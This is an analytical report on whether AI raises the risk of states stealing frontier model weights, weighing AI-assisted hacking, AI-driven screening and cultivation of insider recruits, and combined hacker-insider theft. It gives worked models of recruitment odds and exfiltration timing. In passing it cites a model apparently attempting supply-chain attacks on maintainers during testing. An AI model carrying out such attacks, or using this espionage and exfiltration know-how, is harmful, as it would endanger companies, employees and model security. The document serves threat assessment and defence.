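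Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that none of the hackers it describes had used Anthropic's most capable models. Known campaigns therefore show what hackers did with less capable models against real defenders, while AISI has shown what the best models do when nobody responds. Neither shows how one of the best models would perform against an alert company, which is what a sceptic needs to know.

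### The ceiling argument

The sceptic's main defence of the second premise is still that a top state, with its experts and stock of zero-days, is already near the limit of what hacking can achieve. An attacker needs only a few good ways in, and each extra one adds less than the last. Suppose each suitable flaw gives a state an independent 50% chance of getting the weights. Five flaws would give it a 97% chance, and five more found by an AI model would add only three percentage points.

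But a state with such good odds of hacking in has little need of insiders. The sceptic's argument is stronger where even the best hackers have little chance. That is the case when a company isolates its weights well, because hackers then have no connection to exploit, and neither more skill nor more zero-days will give them one. AI would add little to their chances, and the state would need someone inside. The argument fails for a company that keeps its weights on connected machines behind strong but imperfect defences, because AI could improve the hackers' chances there.

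The argument also assumes that a state's zero-days will last. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders would find about 6% of a given stock within a year. AI now helps software makers find flaws much faster. The Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in the autumn of 2026. If the annual loss rose from 6% to 50%, a state with 100 zero-days would have 50 left after a year instead of 94.

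AI could therefore make a top state's hackers worse off for a while, but the state can also use AI to look for replacement zero-days. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. A state that ignored AI would probably fall behind, so it may need AI to maintain its success rate even if AI adds little to that rate overall.

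### Scarce experts and repeated attempts

Even China and Russia have a limited number of excellent hackers, who have many other targets. An AI company therefore faces much less than a state's full hacking ability unless its weights are among that state's few top-priority targets.

AI could change this by doing the routine work. If it does 80–90% of an operation, as in the campaign Anthropic described, the same experts could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, or put several times as much effort into one company. This estimate is optimistic, because the remaining 10–20% may be the difficult part and checking an unreliable model's claims takes time. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on a hardened network without human help suggests the difficult part is shrinking.

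Cheap labour also lets a state keep trying. A company's network changes constantly as staff install software, open accounts and make mistakes. If a mistake exposes the weights for three days, a human team that checks once a month has about a 10% chance of looking at the right time, while a system that checks every day will check at least once in that time. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an NCSC warning that AI tools can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The flaw that a former OpenAI researcher described, which reportedly stayed open for months, is the kind of opening that repeated checks could find.

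Repeated attempts help less if a thousand copies of one model all overlook the same way in, and more if the state can spread the attempts across the developer, its suppliers, its cloud providers and everyone else who may hold a copy of the weights.

### States with fewer experts

The ceiling argument does not apply to states far from the ceiling. In 2024 the NCSC expected the more sophisticated uses of AI in hacking to be limited to attackers with expertise, money and good training data. By September 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) was reporting that AI had removed the skill advantage that once set state-sponsored hackers apart. Anthropic's cases included Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation producing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

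"Removed" is too strong for elite targets. As far as anyone knows, undergraduates with Claude have not stolen an AI company's weights, and a top state still has better intelligence about its targets and more places to hide. But a country that could not have tried such a theft in 2024 may now be able to make a serious attempt.

Such a country does not have to rely on an American company's model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can then cut them off. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. A long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

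If the seven-month gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. The AI Security Institute cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability, so the gap could be longer.

### Staying hidden from alert defenders

Neither of AISI's ranges had people watching for intruders. In April the institute noted that its models were not penalized for setting off security alerts, and in December there was still no security team to respond to them. A model that learns to attack in these conditions has no incentive to avoid detection.

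Real-world attackers who use AI often aren't stealthy either. In November 2026 the NCSC said that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new and the popular AI hacking tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. It added that future tools might emphasize stealth more. A good state team would presumably not use an unmodified popular tool against OpenAI.

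Defenders can also use AI, and they control the network. The NCSC expects them to keep a structural advantage if they invest in it. But according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, a senior NCSC official thinks AI currently helps attackers more, because companies cannot yet trust automated defences to act alone.

Stealth matters more for stealing model weights than for stealing a password or a few emails, because weights take longer to send out and the company has more chances to notice. An intruder who needs a month to send them has a 74% chance of finishing if the chance of discovery is 1% each day, but only a 21% chance if it is 5%. If the company limits outgoing data so that the same transfer takes a year, the chance of finishing is less than 3% even at a 1% daily risk, however quickly an AI model got the intruder in.

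## How AI could help choose and approach recruits

Recruiting an insider consists largely of research and conversation, and AI models are good at both. This weakens the sceptics' third premise, that AI does not make the human and physical routes much easier, though the premise looks about right for the physical steps.

The most serious obstacle to recruitment is that someone who refuses may report the approach. An intelligence service that knew in advance who would agree would run much less risk. How much AI could help therefore depends more on how well it can identify those people than on how well it can write to them. The table follows the usual stages of recruitment and also covers planting a job applicant.

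| Stage | What AI could change | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting people with access | Link records and infer who does what | Simple research by suspected Chinese operators; stronger results in experiments |
| Assessing them | Rank people by signs of grievance, debt or fear | Scammers estimated how much money they could take from each victim; no known case involving spies |
| Developing a relationship | Write tailored messages and keep up many conversations | Drafts by suspected Chinese operators; long conversations by scammers; experiments |
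| Asking for help | Choose the moment and the wording | None |
| Handling | Translate messages and check what a recruit sends | None |
| Planting an applicant | Write applications, help in interviews, do the job | Well documented, mostly for North Koreans who want wages |

### Official warnings and banned accounts

*Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 paper from the domestic security services of the Five Eyes countries, says that Chinese military intelligence officers or their helpers recruit online by posing as consultants or recruiters for companies outside China. They advertise for policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork and rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. They then interview applicants by video and ask for a trial report. Later, the supposed client asks for more privileged information. Applicants earn a few hundred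 to several thousand dollars per report.

The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that there were thousands of these adverts, and that officers used to contact people directly on LinkedIn but now applicants come to them. China called the allegation "entirely fabricated".

Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts* reports that the alliance's bulletin reflected concern about Beijing using AI to flood job sites with deceptive offers. But the bulletin doesn't mention AI, and a clerk can sort résumés by applicants' likely access. The bulletin is good evidence that spies recruit online in large numbers, but it gives little reason to think they need AI to do it.

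OpenAI has better evidence, because it can see what people ask ChatGPT to do. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts, probably run from China, that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The emails offered paid consulting work to state-level American officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so the model could tailor the message, and another asked for help installing software that swaps faces on live video. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails, and saw no sign of a reply.

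OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar group that claimed to work for a consultancy in Turkey. The group used ChatGPT to translate offers of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy and of payment for classified documents. Its members boasted of using machine learning to find influential people online and of running campaigns to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI could link them to only nine accounts on X and one website, and the group seemed to get few replies.

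Both groups used AI for translation and secretarial work. They were careless to type their plans into an American company's product. A competent intelligence service would run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no outsider could read the requests, so these cases probably represent the less competent state efforts. They do not show that anyone has used AI to decide which employee to approach.

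### Finding out who has access

Spotting possible recruits was already getting easier before language models. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argued that social media had made a long and meticulous process much simpler, and that algorithms could now pick the "right" users out of the data. In *Covert Connections*, US Air Force officer Lisenbee called fake LinkedIn profiles and job offers a low-risk, low-cost way around physical and computer security.

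A top state may also have private files to search. In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers took the background-check records of 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a check, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. An applicant for a security clearance fills in a form of more than 100 pages covering debts, arrests, drug use, some mental health treatment, and relatives and friends abroad. The government asks these questions partly to find out whether a foreign service could bribe or blackmail the applicant, so a foreign service that has the answers can use them to choose whom to approach and how.

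American authorities have also blamed hackers in China for stealing data from the health insurer Anthem, the credit agency Equifax and the hotel group Marriott. The US attorney general, William Barr, said when announcing charges over Equifax in 2020 that such thefts could feed China's development of AI and help it choose intelligence targets. *Foreign Policy* reported the same year that Chinese intelligence had used stolen data to identify undercover CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe.

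The *Foreign Policy* report relies on unnamed former officials, who said the identifications began around 2013. If they are right, China could link large sets of stolen records well before modern language models existed. This supports the sceptic, because it leaves AI less to add.

The personnel records also contain little about the staff of an AI company. A 28-year-old researcher was 17 when the breach became public, and most people who work on AI have never applied for a clearance. The main exception is former officials, whom AI companies have been hiring. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026).

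Language models help most when the information is in ordinary writing instead of neat records. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each person's age, job, income and home town. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The researchers checked the guesses against those of people who had read the same comments, so the model's score didn't suffer when users revealed little about themselves.

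*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen and colleagues, tested whether models could connect pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same person. In the best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten of its answers were correct. Older methods found almost none. An engineer who complains about an employer under a pseudonym may therefore be identifiable.

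Neither experiment involved espionage, but they suggest that AI could work out fairly well who does what at a company. But a job description is an imperfect guide to who can copy the weights. Permissions are internal information, and to learn them, a state would need help from an insider or a way into the company's systems.

### Judging who might agree

A person's willingness to betray an employer is much harder to infer than their home town. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could estimate people's personalities from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own answers to a questionnaire, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation between people. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect personality test would not show who is willing,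 because most people with any given personality never betray their employer.

Hardship is difficult to predict too. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) ran a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as eviction and job loss for about 4,000 American families. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected over many years, but their best models did only slightly better than a simple model that used four. The contest predates today's language models, but a better model cannot recover information missing from the records.

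A service does not always have to predict, though, because some people say publicly that they are angry with their employer, and a stolen credit file may show that someone is already in debt. AI could read everything thousands of employees have written and pick out the few who stand out.

People can do this too, but more slowly. An analyst who spent one working day on each of 3,000 employees would need about 12 years, which a small intelligence service could not spare. A top state could assign 100 analysts and finish in about six weeks, and RAND's highest grade of attacker has 1,000 people for several years. For such a state, saving labour matters less than whether AI picks the right people more often than human analysts do.

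### Twenty-five wrong approaches instead of 199

Accuracy matters so much because few people are willing to help. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, 15 of whom would agree to help a foreign service if asked. The numbers in this example are invented.

An intelligence service that picked people at random would approach 199 who refuse for every one who agrees. If each refused approach has a 5% chance of being reported to the company, the chance that none of the 199 is reported is about 1 in 27,000.

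Suppose an AI system screens the staff first, catching 80% of the 15 willing people (12) and wrongly flagging 10% of the other 2,985 (about 299). By most standards this is a bad test, because fewer than one in 25 of the people it flags would agree. But the service now faces only about 25 wrong approaches for each right one, and the chance that none of those 25 is reported is about 28%.

These are averages, and a service might be lucky and find a willing person early. If a fraction p of the people it approaches would agree, and each of the others has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that it hears a yes before anyone reports it is:

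p ÷ (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

The screen raises p from 0.005 to about 0.039 and the result from about 9% to about 45%. The table also includes a worse screen and a better one.

| Screen | Willing people flagged | Others flagged | Wrong approaches per right one | Chance of a yes before a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2,985 | 199 | 9% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 25% | 7.5 | 746 | 100 | 17% |
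| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 12 | 299 | 25 | 45% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 13.5 | 60 | 4 | 82% |

Halving false alarms would help the service more than catching every willing person. If the 80% screen caught all 15 willing people, the chance of an early yes would rise only from 45% to 50%. If it still caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the others instead of 10%, the chance would rise to 62%.

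So even a mediocre way of screening potential recruits could make recruitment several times more likely to succeed. If AI can provide one and an intelligence service has nothing comparable already, the third premise is false.

### How far to trust the example

Nobody has published a test of a screen like this, and an intelligence service would struggle to build one because there are few known spies for a model to learn from. In a 2017 study for a US defence research centre, Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. Hardly any of them resembled a young machine-learning engineer with valuable shares in their employer.

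An intelligence service has more data than the public does, including records of people who turned it down. But it rarely learns whether the people it never approached would have said yes, so it can't easily measure how many willing recruits it misses. A language model could rank potential recruits using general knowledge about why people betray employers, without needing a large set of past cases. The service would still have little way of checking whether the rankings were any good.

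Comparing AI with random approaches also overstates its benefit, because no competent intelligence service chooses people at random. Its officers already look for access, grievances and money troubles, so AI should be compared with an experienced officer. If the officer's judgement is as good as the worse screen in the table, AI that matches the middle screen raises the chance of an early yes from 17% to 45%. If the officer already matches the middle screen, the same AI adds only speed.

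An intelligence service also doesn't usually begin by asking someone to commit a crime. Someone who ignores an advert for dull consulting work has nothing to report, and an applicant dropped after one interview may never suspect anything. That could push the chance that an approach to the wrong person gets reported well below 5%. If the chance is 1%, a service with no screen has about a 33% chance of getting a yes before anyone reports it, and the middle screen raises that to about 80%. The job adverts described in the Five Eyes warning may therefore have made exposure much less likely without any help from AI.

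Some recruits volunteer, so a better way of choosing whom to approach makes no difference in their cases. Robert Hanssen offered his services to Soviet intelligence, and many of the people in Herbig's study were also volunteers.

The biggest problem with the example is that it treats all 3,000 staff as useful. Suppose only 30 of them can copy the weights, and that these 30 are no more or less willing than anyone else. There is then about an 86% chance that none of them would agree, in which case screening would not help. An intelligence service could also study 30 people without AI. AI-assisted selection therefore matters most when a company lets hundreds of people copy its weights, or when a state is searching a wider group that includes contractors, data-centre technicians and suppliers' staff.

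In the example, willingness is also a fixed trait that a service can only discover, but real recruiters try to create it. If patient cultivation raised the number of willing people from 15 to 30, it would halve the number of unwilling people approached for each willing one, even without screening.

### Keeping up many conversations

Cultivating a recruit takes up an officer's time, and AI could save much of it. The best public evidence comes from criminals. OpenAI described a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, whose operators seem to have been dealing with hundreds of Indonesian men at once. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men and passed them on to human scammers on Telegram, who used ChatGPT and some automation.

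The scammers also used AI to produce daily reports on each victim, including an estimate of how much money they could take from him at the end. These estimates resemble the ranking a spy agency might want, but the scammers calculated the values themselves, for people who were already talking and paying. The operation still needed supervisors and separate teams of human staff. OpenAI based its account mainly on what the scammers typed, and could not confirm that they took in thousands of dollars a day, as they appeared to.

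Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could also build trust over time. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 22 people exchanged messages over a week with both a human and a language model, without knowing that one of them was a machine. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its final request, compared with 18% for the human's. The study was very small and the request was harmless, so it is weak evidence that AI could persuade someone to betray an employer. It does suggest that people may not notice when AI is being used to cultivate them by text.

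Larger experiments have measured persuasion on political and social questions. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

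A much bigger study found personal data less valuable than that result suggested. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect. Training a model to persuade, and having it pack its replies with factual claims, had much larger effects. The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate.

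These experiments support the idea that AI can write good messages to possible recruits. They leave open whether it can talk anyone into a serious crime, because changing one's view of a policy in ten minutes carries no risk, while an engineer who copies a model's weights could go to prison and lose a very well-paid career.

AI's larger effect may be on choosing whom to recruit. An intelligence service with 300 potential recruits cannot ask each of them to steal something, but an AI system could hold harmless conversations with all of them for months. Some would mention debts, a quarrel with a manager or doubts about the company. If one officer can manage ten such conversations, doing this by hand would take 30 officers. Automation could therefore help the service choose more accurately before anyone makes a risky request.

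No public case shows a state doing this. Messaging 300 people would also give them the chance to discuss it with each other, and a company that found the same stranger befriending a dozen employees would have good reason to investigate.

### Job applicants with false identities

A state can also send someone to apply for a job instead of looking for a willing employee. AI has already made this easier. North Korean computer workers are the best-known example. They take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send their wages home.

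OpenAI banned accounts whose behaviour matched these schemes. The users automated writing résumés to fit particular job adverts, and had ChatGPT help with coding tests and interview questions as they came up. They also drafted messages to recruit people in the United States who would receive company laptops, so that the worker could log in from abroad and appear to be in the country. OpenAI could not tell how many of them got jobs. It pointed out that its investigators could see each step because the users had relied on AI throughout.

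Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to win and keep jobs at large American technology companies, although they seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. A scheme meant to earn wages can evidently also expose secrets. US prosecutors said the same year that workers in one such scheme had accessed export-controlled military data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

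According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its November 2026 share listing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The statement about false applicants is more than a formality because it describes something that had already happened, whereas companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic did not publicly link the applicants to theft of its weights.

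An impostor who gets hired is still far from being able to copy a model. The security firm KnowBe4 hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The new employee began loading malicious software as soon as the company laptop arrived, and security staff cut off the laptop within half an hour. A more patient impostor at an AI company might last longer, but would have to earn trust and move into one of the few jobs with access to the weights. The company can also require people in those jobs to work in its offices, where face-swapping software wouldn't help an impostor.

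A top state also needs this trick less than North Korea does. China has many excellent AI researchers who could pass an interview under their own names, so helping an unqualified applicant look competent adds little to its chances of placing someone in a senior research job.

AI could still change the risks for a top state. A planted employee who works remotely from abroad never has to enter the company's country. If the employee is found out, the intelligence service loses a false identity and perhaps a paid helper who keeps the work laptops, but its own agent stays free. This removes one of the main disadvantages of human spying compared with hacking, at least for remote jobs. Suppliers and contractors probably offer more of those jobs than the teams that look after model weights.

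### Trust, meetings and handling

Sceptics can accept most of this and still say that AI improves only the early stages of recruitment. A list of promising candidates is of little use until somebody persuades one of them to take a serious risk, then keeps that person calm, paid and undetected.

The case of Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, alleged Chinese agents who looked for recruits in the US Navy, shows how much of this work can involve travel and meetings. The Justice Department (2025) alleges that Chen visited a naval base in Washington State, contacted a Navy employee over social media, and then flew to Guangzhou in April 2024 and March 2025 to discuss pay and tasks with intelligence officers. Leaving a cash payment in a locker took several people in two countries. A language model could have found the Navy employee's profile in seconds, but someone would still have had to deliver the cash.

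But recruiters do not always need to meet recruits in person. The Chinese officer who recruited the sailor Jinchao Wei first contacted him on social media. Every step described in the Five Eyes bulletin, from the advert to the payment, can take place online. These recruits mostly sold reports or documents they could already read, a few at a time.

Copying a model's weights is much harder and riskier for a recruit. The employee has to defeat controls designed to prevent it, possibly with a colleague's help, and a mistake could lead to arrest the same day. The recruit may want proof that the buyer is real, an escape plan and a person to trust if things go wrong. AI might answer technical questions or offer reassurance at any hour, but there is no public evidence that a frightened recruit would rely on AI for this support, or that an intelligence service would let AI manage its most valuable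 source.

The third premise is therefore weakest for finding and sorting people, where AI can already do much of the work, and strongest for the final request and everything after it. How much those later steps matter depends on what the state wants from its recruit. An employee who must steal the weights alone needs a great deal of trust and handling, much more than one who only has to answer a few questions about where the company stores them.

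## Operations that combine hacking with help from inside

An employee who can tell a spy where a company stores its model weights may still be unable to reach the machine, read the files or get a copy out. If the state has good hackers, they can do those steps instead. That possibility casts doubt on the sceptics' fourth premise, that the routes to theft are separate and better hacking does not help with the others.

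RAND's feasibility scores do little to show whether AI-automated hacking matters if states steal model weights through insiders and physical access, because RAND rated each technique separately and did not account for an attacker's ability to combine several.

### What an employee may be unable to do

People at an AI company who could not steal a model's weights alone could still help a team of hackers, because each has some of the access or knowledge the theft requires. A researcher may use the model through an interface that never releases the weights. A systems administrator may control the servers without holding the encryption keys. A technician at the data centre can touch the disks but may not know which ones hold the weights, and a security analyst may know what the alarms detect but have no access to the model.

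Monitoring also makes it harder to steal a whole model, because hardly anyone has a work reason to send one to an outside address. Linwei Ding's uploads at Google, by contrast, looked enough like ordinary work to escape notice for about 19 months.

How long the thief has to go unnoticed depends on the connection speed. Two terabytes (16 trillion bits) take about 4.4 hours to send at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 185 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second. The file may also get bigger. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expected the largest models to reach ten terabytes by April 2027.

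| Connection speed | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 10 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 93 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 2.5 years |

An employee with a fast connection could finish transferring the weights in one shift, but if the connection is slow, somebody has to keep a hidden transfer running for months, through restarts, software updates and security checks. Few researchers or technicians know how to do that, but state hackers do it routinely.

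Copying the weights to a portable drive avoids sending them over the network. A good drive can write about a gigabyte per second, so copying two terabytes takes a little over half an hour. But someone has to connect the drive to a machine that can read the weights and then carry it out of the building. The people who can enter the server room often don't have accounts that can open the files. Hackers who control such an account could use it to open the files for a technician who has connected a drive.

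Even a network with no intended outside connection may not be completely sealed. Many classified networks run automatic tests for leaks, and one expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. An employee would be unlikely to notice one in time, but software already planted inside could wait for it. A gigabit connection open for ten minutes would carry only 75 gigabytes, so sending two terabytes would take 27 such connections.

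### A formula for steps that depend on each other

Let a be the chance that the state gets inside help, and t the chance that the technical work then succeeds. If the theft needs both, its chance of success is:

h = a × t

Suppose a is 0.8, so the state will probably find someone. If AI raises t from 0.3 to 0.6, h doubles from 0.24 to 0.48. The state can also try a purely remote attack, which has a chance r = 0.2 of succeeding. Under the formula for separate routes, the overall chance of theft, P, then rises from about 0.39 to about 0.58.

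In this example r does not change, which could happen if a company's outer defences still kept hackers out but its internal defences no longer stopped an intruder whom an employee had let in. If AI also raised r from 0.2 to 0.6, P would reach 0.79.

The table keeps r at 0.2 and shows how the effect of better technical work depends on the chance of getting inside help.

| Chance of inside help (a) | P when t = 0.3 | P when t = 0.6 | Increase |
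|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

If a state's spies need hackers to finish the theft, hacking matters more the better those spies are at recruiting insiders. A sceptic who thinks that China can recruit almost anyone should therefore worry a great deal about what its hackers can do with the recruits. Confidence in the spies is a reason to dismiss hacking only if they could get the weights without it.

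Small improvements also compound, because the technical work has several steps. If there are three steps and each succeeds 67% of the time, t, the chance that all three succeed, is about 0.3. Raising each step's success rate to 84% roughly doubles t, to about 0.6.

Better hackers can also make more people worth recruiting. In the earlier example of a company with 3,000 staff, one person in 200 would agree to help. If only the 30 people who can copy the weights are useful, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them would agree. If hackers could work with any of 300 people who have ordinary access to the right systems, the chance would rise to 78%.

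Whether the state would prefer the larger group depends on t. Suppose a recruit who can copy the weights succeeds 90% of the time, and hackers with an ordinary recruit succeed 10% of the time. The chance of theft is about 13% if the state looks for the first kind of recruit and 8% if it looks for the second, so it does better to look for the first. If AI raises the hackers' success rate from 10% to 40%, the chance of theft with an ordinary recruit rises to 31%, which makes that the much better choice. These figures assume that the state can find anyone who is willing, which is the hard part, although the larger group gives it ten times as many people to search.

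People may also agree more readily to hand over a login than to carry a drive past a guard, because it is a smaller and less frightening request. Before anyone approaches an insider, hackers who have already broken into the company's email can see who has access to what and who is unhappy.

Like the formula for separate routes, this one treats the chances as independent, although a company that detects intruders well will stop many remote attacks and many combined ones. The formula also leaves out the chance of exposure that each extra person adds. A recruit may confess, or hackers may trip an alarm that leads investigators to the recruit.

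Nobody has published a measurement of t for stealing weights. The closest thing to one is the UK AI Security Institute's test on its hardened simulated network, where models started with roughly the access an employee might have given them. The jump in success from one model to the next suggests that t may be rising quickly, at least for taking control of a network that nobody is defending.

Past operations suggest that technical labour can be scarcer than access. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the SolarWinds hackers gained access to 18,000 organisations but went further in only about 200, where they controlled every attack by hand. The hackers were picking the most valuable targets, so labour was probably not the only limit. State hackers, including the group linked to Midnight Blizzard, have begun to automate this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report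 September 2026* (2026).

### Who supplied which step

No publicly known theft of model weights has combined hacking with help from insiders. Insiders and hackers have divided the work in other known operations, and one recent attempt used the name of an AI company.

| Case | What people supplied | What hackers supplied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, from about 2007 | Reportedly, information about the plant and a way to carry the software in | Software that sabotaged the machinery | Damaged centrifuges |
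| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | Passwords and approval of logins, sometimes for money | A search of the network and copying of files | Stolen source code and other data |
| Impersonation of an Anthropic employee, 2026 | A password, if the victim fell for the trick | A false identity and the emails | No confirmed break-in |

Stuxnet is the best example of an operation that needed both hacking and help from inside. The Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz kept its control systems off the internet, so remote hackers could not reach them. According to a 2019 Yahoo News report cited by RAND, a visiting mechanic plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's machine. Yahoo News also reported that he gathered information about the plant that helped the programmers target their software.

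The operation apparently stopped depending on the recruit. The security firm Symantec traced the infections of 2009 and 2010 to five organisations with a presence in Iran, and Yahoo News described the targets as contractors that worked on industrial control systems. Their staff probably carried the software into Natanz without knowing it. Better software seems to have let the planners use these workers instead of a recruit.

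Other states have used similar methods. RAND cites a study by the security firm ESET of 17 sets of malicious software that, over 15 years, used USB devices to get into isolated networks. ESET suspected that a state was behind every one. Almost half ran automatically when someone plugged in the device, so the person did not have to be a willing helper or even open a file.

Stuxnet is better evidence that an insider can help hackers gain access than that one can help them steal data, because a mechanic who can sneak a small program into a building may never get another chance to collect anything.

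Lapsus$ shows that hackers can sometimes buy inside help cheaply. It was a loose group that included several teenagers in Britain and Brazil. Microsoft, one of its victims, reported in March 2022 that the group paid employees, suppliers and business partners of its targets for passwords or for approving a login. Lapsus$ advertised openly for insiders and said it wanted access, not data. The journalist Brian Krebs found one offer of up to $20,000 a week to staff at American phone companies.

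The hackers then did the searching and copying themselves. They published about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft's source code and claimed to have taken a terabyte from Nvidia. Public accounts rarely show which thefts depended on a bribe, because the group also tricked people and bought passwords that others had stolen.

Some accounts overstate how many companies the hacking group Lapsus$ reached through Okta, a firm that manages logins. RAND says the group got access to 366 companies after entering through one of Okta's suppliers. Okta's final review found that the hackers had controlled one support engineer's computer for 25 minutes and had entered only two customers' accounts.

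The teenagers in Lapsus$ managed all this without AI, but they wanted source code, which is easy to copy once someone has an ordinary employee's login. In the formula, t was already high for that target. It is lower for model weights in a restricted store, where an attacker would need more than the same purchased login. The Lapsus$ thefts are therefore weak evidence that a state hardly needs AI to steal weights.

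The 2026 case did not involve a recruited insider. In February, hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). *Hallucinating Credibility* (Proofpoint, 2026) describes how the same group impersonated prominent economists and AI experts in July. The emails typically proposed a joint project and then led the target to a website that stole passwords.

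Proofpoint, an email security firm, calls the group TA419. It linked the group to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). China has long denied such operations. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026) reports that researchers had found no confirmed break-in or leak, although the campaign may have been larger than they could see.

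This is poor evidence that China is trying to steal weights. The group targeted fewer than ten people, all of them outside the AI companies, and Proofpoint concluded that it was interested in how the United States makes policy. Nobody at Anthropic helped, knowingly or not. But the case shows that hackers expect people to trust an AI company's name. If they sent the same email to one of the supposed sender's colleagues, that colleague could unknowingly give them a working login.

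### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known account of weights being stolen using both hacking and inside help is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025. In it, China steals a model called Agent-2 from a leading American company in early 2027. An insider with administrator credentials, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, provides the access, and hackers use it to copy the weights from many servers at once. Dean's accompanying security forecast quantifies the scenario's assumptions.

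Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company worked directly with model weights in December 2024. He separately estimated that five of the 1,000 people with access to the company's most important research ideas were leaking them to China at that time, either as spies or under pressure. This is roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. His estimate for December 2026 was 20 out of 2,000.

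In the forecast, China has people inside the company for two years before it steals the weights. This fits the idea that insider access alone is not enough, but does not prove it, since China might have waited until a model was worth the risk. An insider who leaks ideas may also have no way to reach the weights.

The kind of theft Dean envisioned for spring 2027, ten terabytes over two months, needs an average transfer rate of only about 15 megabits per second. He expected the file to shrink to five terabytes by the end of that year as AI research made models more efficient, which would make theft even easier.

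Some of his predictions for December 2026 can now face the facts.

| Subject | Dean's forecast for December 2026 | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the leading US company's weights | Level 3 of 5 | Reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 |
| AI hacking ability | Half of the tasks that take five experts five hours | The best models reliably take over a hardened test network |
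| Staff leaking research ideas to China | 20 of 2,000 | Unknown |
| Size of the largest models | 8 terabytes | Companies do not publish it |

AI hacking has developed about as fast as Dean forecast, or slightly faster, as far as anyone can compare his measure with tests on simulated networks. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026. That looks wrong so far, because the main Chinese developers still release competing models.

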